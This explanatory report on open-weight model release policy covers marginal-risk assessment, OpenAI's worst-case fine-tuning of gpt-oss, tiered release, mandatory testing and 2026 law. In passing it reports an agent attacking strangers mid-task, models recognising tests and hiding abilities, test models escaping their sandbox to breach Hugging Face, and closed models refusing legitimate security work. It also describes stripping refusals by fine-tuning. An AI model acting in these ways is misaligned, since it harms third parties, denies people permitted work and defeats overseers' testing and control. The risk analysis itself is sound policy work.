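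The steps also help explain why people disagree. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse and found six incomplete. For example, some described a threat in detail but didn't assess how much of it existed before open models. Such a study may be right about the danger and still give no reason to blame the release.

The estimated added risk of a release depends on what the assessor compares the new model with. Suppose a novice has a 2 per cent chance of finishing some harmful project with a search engine, 5 per cent with the best existing open model, and 5.5 per cent with the new model. The new model adds 3.5 percentage points over the search engine but only 0.5 over the existing model. Both figures are correct, and a developer that wants to publish the model has a reason to quote the smaller one.

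Kapoor and colleagues do not offer their method as a complete guide to releasing models. It has no step for weighing the benefits of a release against the added risk, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. It also covers only deliberate misuse, so it would miss an agent that attacks strangers while doing an innocent task, as Claude Mythos 5 did in July 2026.

### Who would gain from the model?

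A model may help a beginner even if a virologist would learn nothing new from it. Zhang, in a master's project at Tsinghua University, therefore argues that developers should describe the attacker they have in mind before they start testing, much as medical researchers write down their analysis plan before a trial. The proposed profile has six parts: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment and other infrastructure, money, and time.

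Most current policies are much vaguer about who the attackers might be. One of the more precise, from the company Magic, describes a malicious person with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power. Others mention "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" attackers without defining either term, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no attackers. Zhang finds that major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly published no such policies, although they have the least control over their models after release.

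How worrying a test result is can depend on who the attacker is. After testing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI estimated that the model would solve 75 per cent of a set of professional-level hacking challenges if given 367 attempts at each. That is worrying if the attacker is searching public code for flaws on a private computer, where a model could try that often. It is fairly reassuring if the attacker is inside a company's network, because hundreds of failures would probably set off an alarm.

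Open weights complicate profiles like these, because one attacker can use another's work. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI did not ask it to consider what would happen if, say, a biology start-up retrained gpt-oss extensively and then published the new weights. A beginner who downloaded that version would benefit from the start-up's money and expertise without having either. People who download modified image models already benefit from other users' skill. An assessor who considers only the beginner's own resources will underestimate what the beginner can do.

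### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's 2025 test drew on all three methods. Other developers of open-weight models had mostly measured how often their models refused harmful requests, a measure of little use when users can remove the refusals. OpenAI instead tried to make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two models it planned to publish, as dangerous as it could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test.

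The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and at least $1 million for computing, who could retrain a finished model but not build an equally good one from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general ability did not decline.

They then trained separate versions for biology and hacking. They taught the biology version to search the web, answer specialist questions and find mistakes that OpenAI's closed model o3 had inserted into laboratory procedures. The hacking version trained on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player has to break into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. The researchers blocked websites that contained the solutions.

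OpenAI wanted to know whether either version would reach its "High" level. In biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The company also compared gpt-oss with o3 and three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The models' biology scores in the table are percentages taken from PaperNotes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a summary of the research. The experts' scores come from the research itself and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

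| Biology test | gpt-oss before fine-tuning | gpt-oss fine-tuned for biology | Best other open model | o3 without refusals | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 68.0 | 75.7 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 76.9 | 80 |
| Long questions about biological threats | 0.0 | 71.5 | 76.8 (Qwen 3) | 72.0 | about 20 |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 26.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek) | 39.2 | 54 |
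| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 23.0 | 25.7 | 18.4 (DeepSeek) | 32.2 | 36.4 |

The two models in the first row were practically level, but the sources differ on which scored higher. Wallace and colleagues write that gpt-oss beat o3 by one point, whereas the model card puts o3 first and Zhang gives o3's lead as 1.2 points, as in the table.

The zero in the second row shows why refusals are a poor measure of an open model's danger. The original gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained away the refusals, but before it gave the model any extra training in biology, the model scored 62.5. On laboratory errors, the extra training helped only a little, and the model stayed far below the experts.

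Fine-tuning made even less difference to hacking. On professional-level challenges, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 3 percentage points below o3. None of the models got through any of five simulated networks without hints. Gpt-oss failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Later agents have largely overcome these, so the result is weak evidence about the open models of late 2026.

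OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level even after this training, and the company published the weights on 5 August 2025.

### How reassuring was the result?

The test was much more demanding than counting refusals, and OpenAI put more effort into it than most criminals could. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their software for running the model was simple, so a determined group might get more capability out of the model.

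gpt-oss fell short of o3, but that is also limited reassurance because METR describes o3 as close to the High level. METR reports that o3 had beaten the experts' scores in three of four biology tests, all except finding errors in published laboratory procedures. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it has not revealed which scores would count as High, so outsiders can't tell how close gpt-oss came.

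METR was one of three outside reviewers of the method. It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine of them, including the training on laboratory errors. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its published review, and OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an unpublished draft. METR says its conclusions did not change. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the model, so its review is stronger support for the quality of the test than for the decision to publish.

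### When the baseline moves

OpenAI's other argument for publishing was that gpt-oss would add little to what open models could already do in biology. OpenAI at first compared it mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio, a non-profit that assessed the models, found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally better. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the testing, and OpenAI's own tests showed that they were competitive with the fine-tuned model. Their arrival lowered gpt-oss's marginal risk, even though its capabilities had not changed.

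Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that a decision made in this way rests on "a moving target". They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests. Each new model raises the baseline for the next one, so small increases can add up to a large one.

If each release raised the existing risk by 5 per cent, the risk after *n* releases would be 1.05^*n* times what it was at the start.

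| Releases so far | Rise caused by the latest release | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 5% | 63% |
| 20 | 5% | 165% |

A rule that allowed any release adding less than 10 per cent would let all 20 developers publish. A fixed limit of 50 per cent above the starting level would stop the ninth release, which would take the total rise from 48 to 55 per cent. Wallace and colleagues similarly warn developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of open releases could reach dangerous levels without any single large jump.

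A defender of OpenAI can reply that withholding one model would not have stopped the series. If a rival publishes an equally capable model three months later, the developer of the ninth model can keep the rise at 48 per cent only for those three months, during which everyone else goes without a useful model. If an equivalent is already available, withholding the model achieves almost nothing.

The reply works for a single developer whose model has equivalents, but not for one whose model is clearly ahead of every other open model, as Kimi K3 was in hacking when Moonshot published it. As an industry-wide policy, it is open to the objection that Shevlane and Dafoe raised, because all 20 developers could use the same excuse. A fixed limit avoids this problem only if it applies to every developer. Otherwise the cautious ones stop and the rest carry on.

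A limit would also have to account for more than openness. In *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) cite research that attributes many harms less to a model's openness than to its capability and wide availability. The many sexual images generated by Grok, a closed service, fit that view. Smith, Patel and colleagues too want assessors to consider both absolute and marginal risk.

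### Tiered release

A developer can also vary access according to what a model can do. In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose a tiered system in which more capable models have to meet stricter conditions before release. Developers would publish a model's weights only if they had credible evidence that they had dealt with the risks. In their later article, they suggest that the weights of some future models might be available only to verified users for approved purposes, as with some medical databases.

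The law firm Mishcon de Reya also favours tiers, for practical reasons. Its *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) points out that closed models regularly refuse legitimate security work, such as testing a client's systems with written permission. Running an open-weight model locally, it says, is currently the only reliable way to do such work. The firm would prefer a system that gives professionals fuller access and holds them accountable for how they use it.

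Access tiers are easier to maintain when people use the model through its owner's service. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but copies soon spread online. Kapoor and colleagues cite that release as evidence that such limits are hard to enforce. A tier that shares weights therefore has to be kept small or reserved for models that would do limited damage if they leaked.

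People who value openness for its own sake lose something under any system of tiers, because somebody has to decide who qualifies. An unknown researcher or a small company in a poor country may find it harder than a large bank to prove good intentions. The objection to tiers is stronger if the developer decides, since the applicant may be a competitor.

### Mandatory testing

In the July 2026 dispute over open weights, Dario Amodei proposed that governments require safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover hacking, biology and whether the model behaves as its developer intends. In his statement for Anthropic, he points to industry proposals that would entirely exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. He believes the idea is close to consensus and welcomes the Trump administration's recent moves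 towards it.

Regulatory capture is a worry here too, because a test like OpenAI's could cost more than $1 million in computing alone. Mishcon de Reya thinks the right answer is an exemption based on capability, but that AI companies should not set the cut-off by themselves. The firm also thinks a testing rule is easier to justify legally than a rule against openness, because regulators usually deal with foreseeable harm, not with how a company licenses its product.

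The July letter opposed "premature restrictions" but did not say whether compulsory tests would be among them. Mishcon de Reya has a broader doubt about keeping weights closed. Like Toner, it expects powerful abilities to spread eventually, so it thinks closed weights can only delay this.

Testing also settles less than Amodei's proposal implies. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability may stay hidden. A law that requires testing must also specify which results would prevent a release. The government tests of Kimi K3, for example, did not stop Moonshot from publishing it. Zhang observes that government bodies regard limits on publishing frontier weights as one of the strongest safeguards, but have no clear procedure for deciding when to impose them.

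A rule that applies only at release would also fail to prevent some accidents. According to Mishcon de Reya, in July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of closed models with their refusals reduced. The models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI took about ten days to identify the problem. No decision about publishing weights could have prevented this, because the models were running on OpenAI's own computers.

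Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China's government would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to what Amodei proposes. Zhang notes that it requires developers of general-purpose models to document their work and disclose information about it, though open models are exempt from some of these duties. Under Article 55, developers of models that the Act classes as posing a "systemic risk", whether open or closed, must also evaluate them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. But the Act does not require developers to get government permission before publishing weights.

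California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law will also require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's law requires companies to explain how they judge their models but lets them choose their own thresholds.

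China's 2023 rules on generative AI also cover both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that these rules focused mainly on content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less on testing for unexpected abilities. US federal officials dealt with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's two models separately and did not set a general standard for which test results should stop a release.
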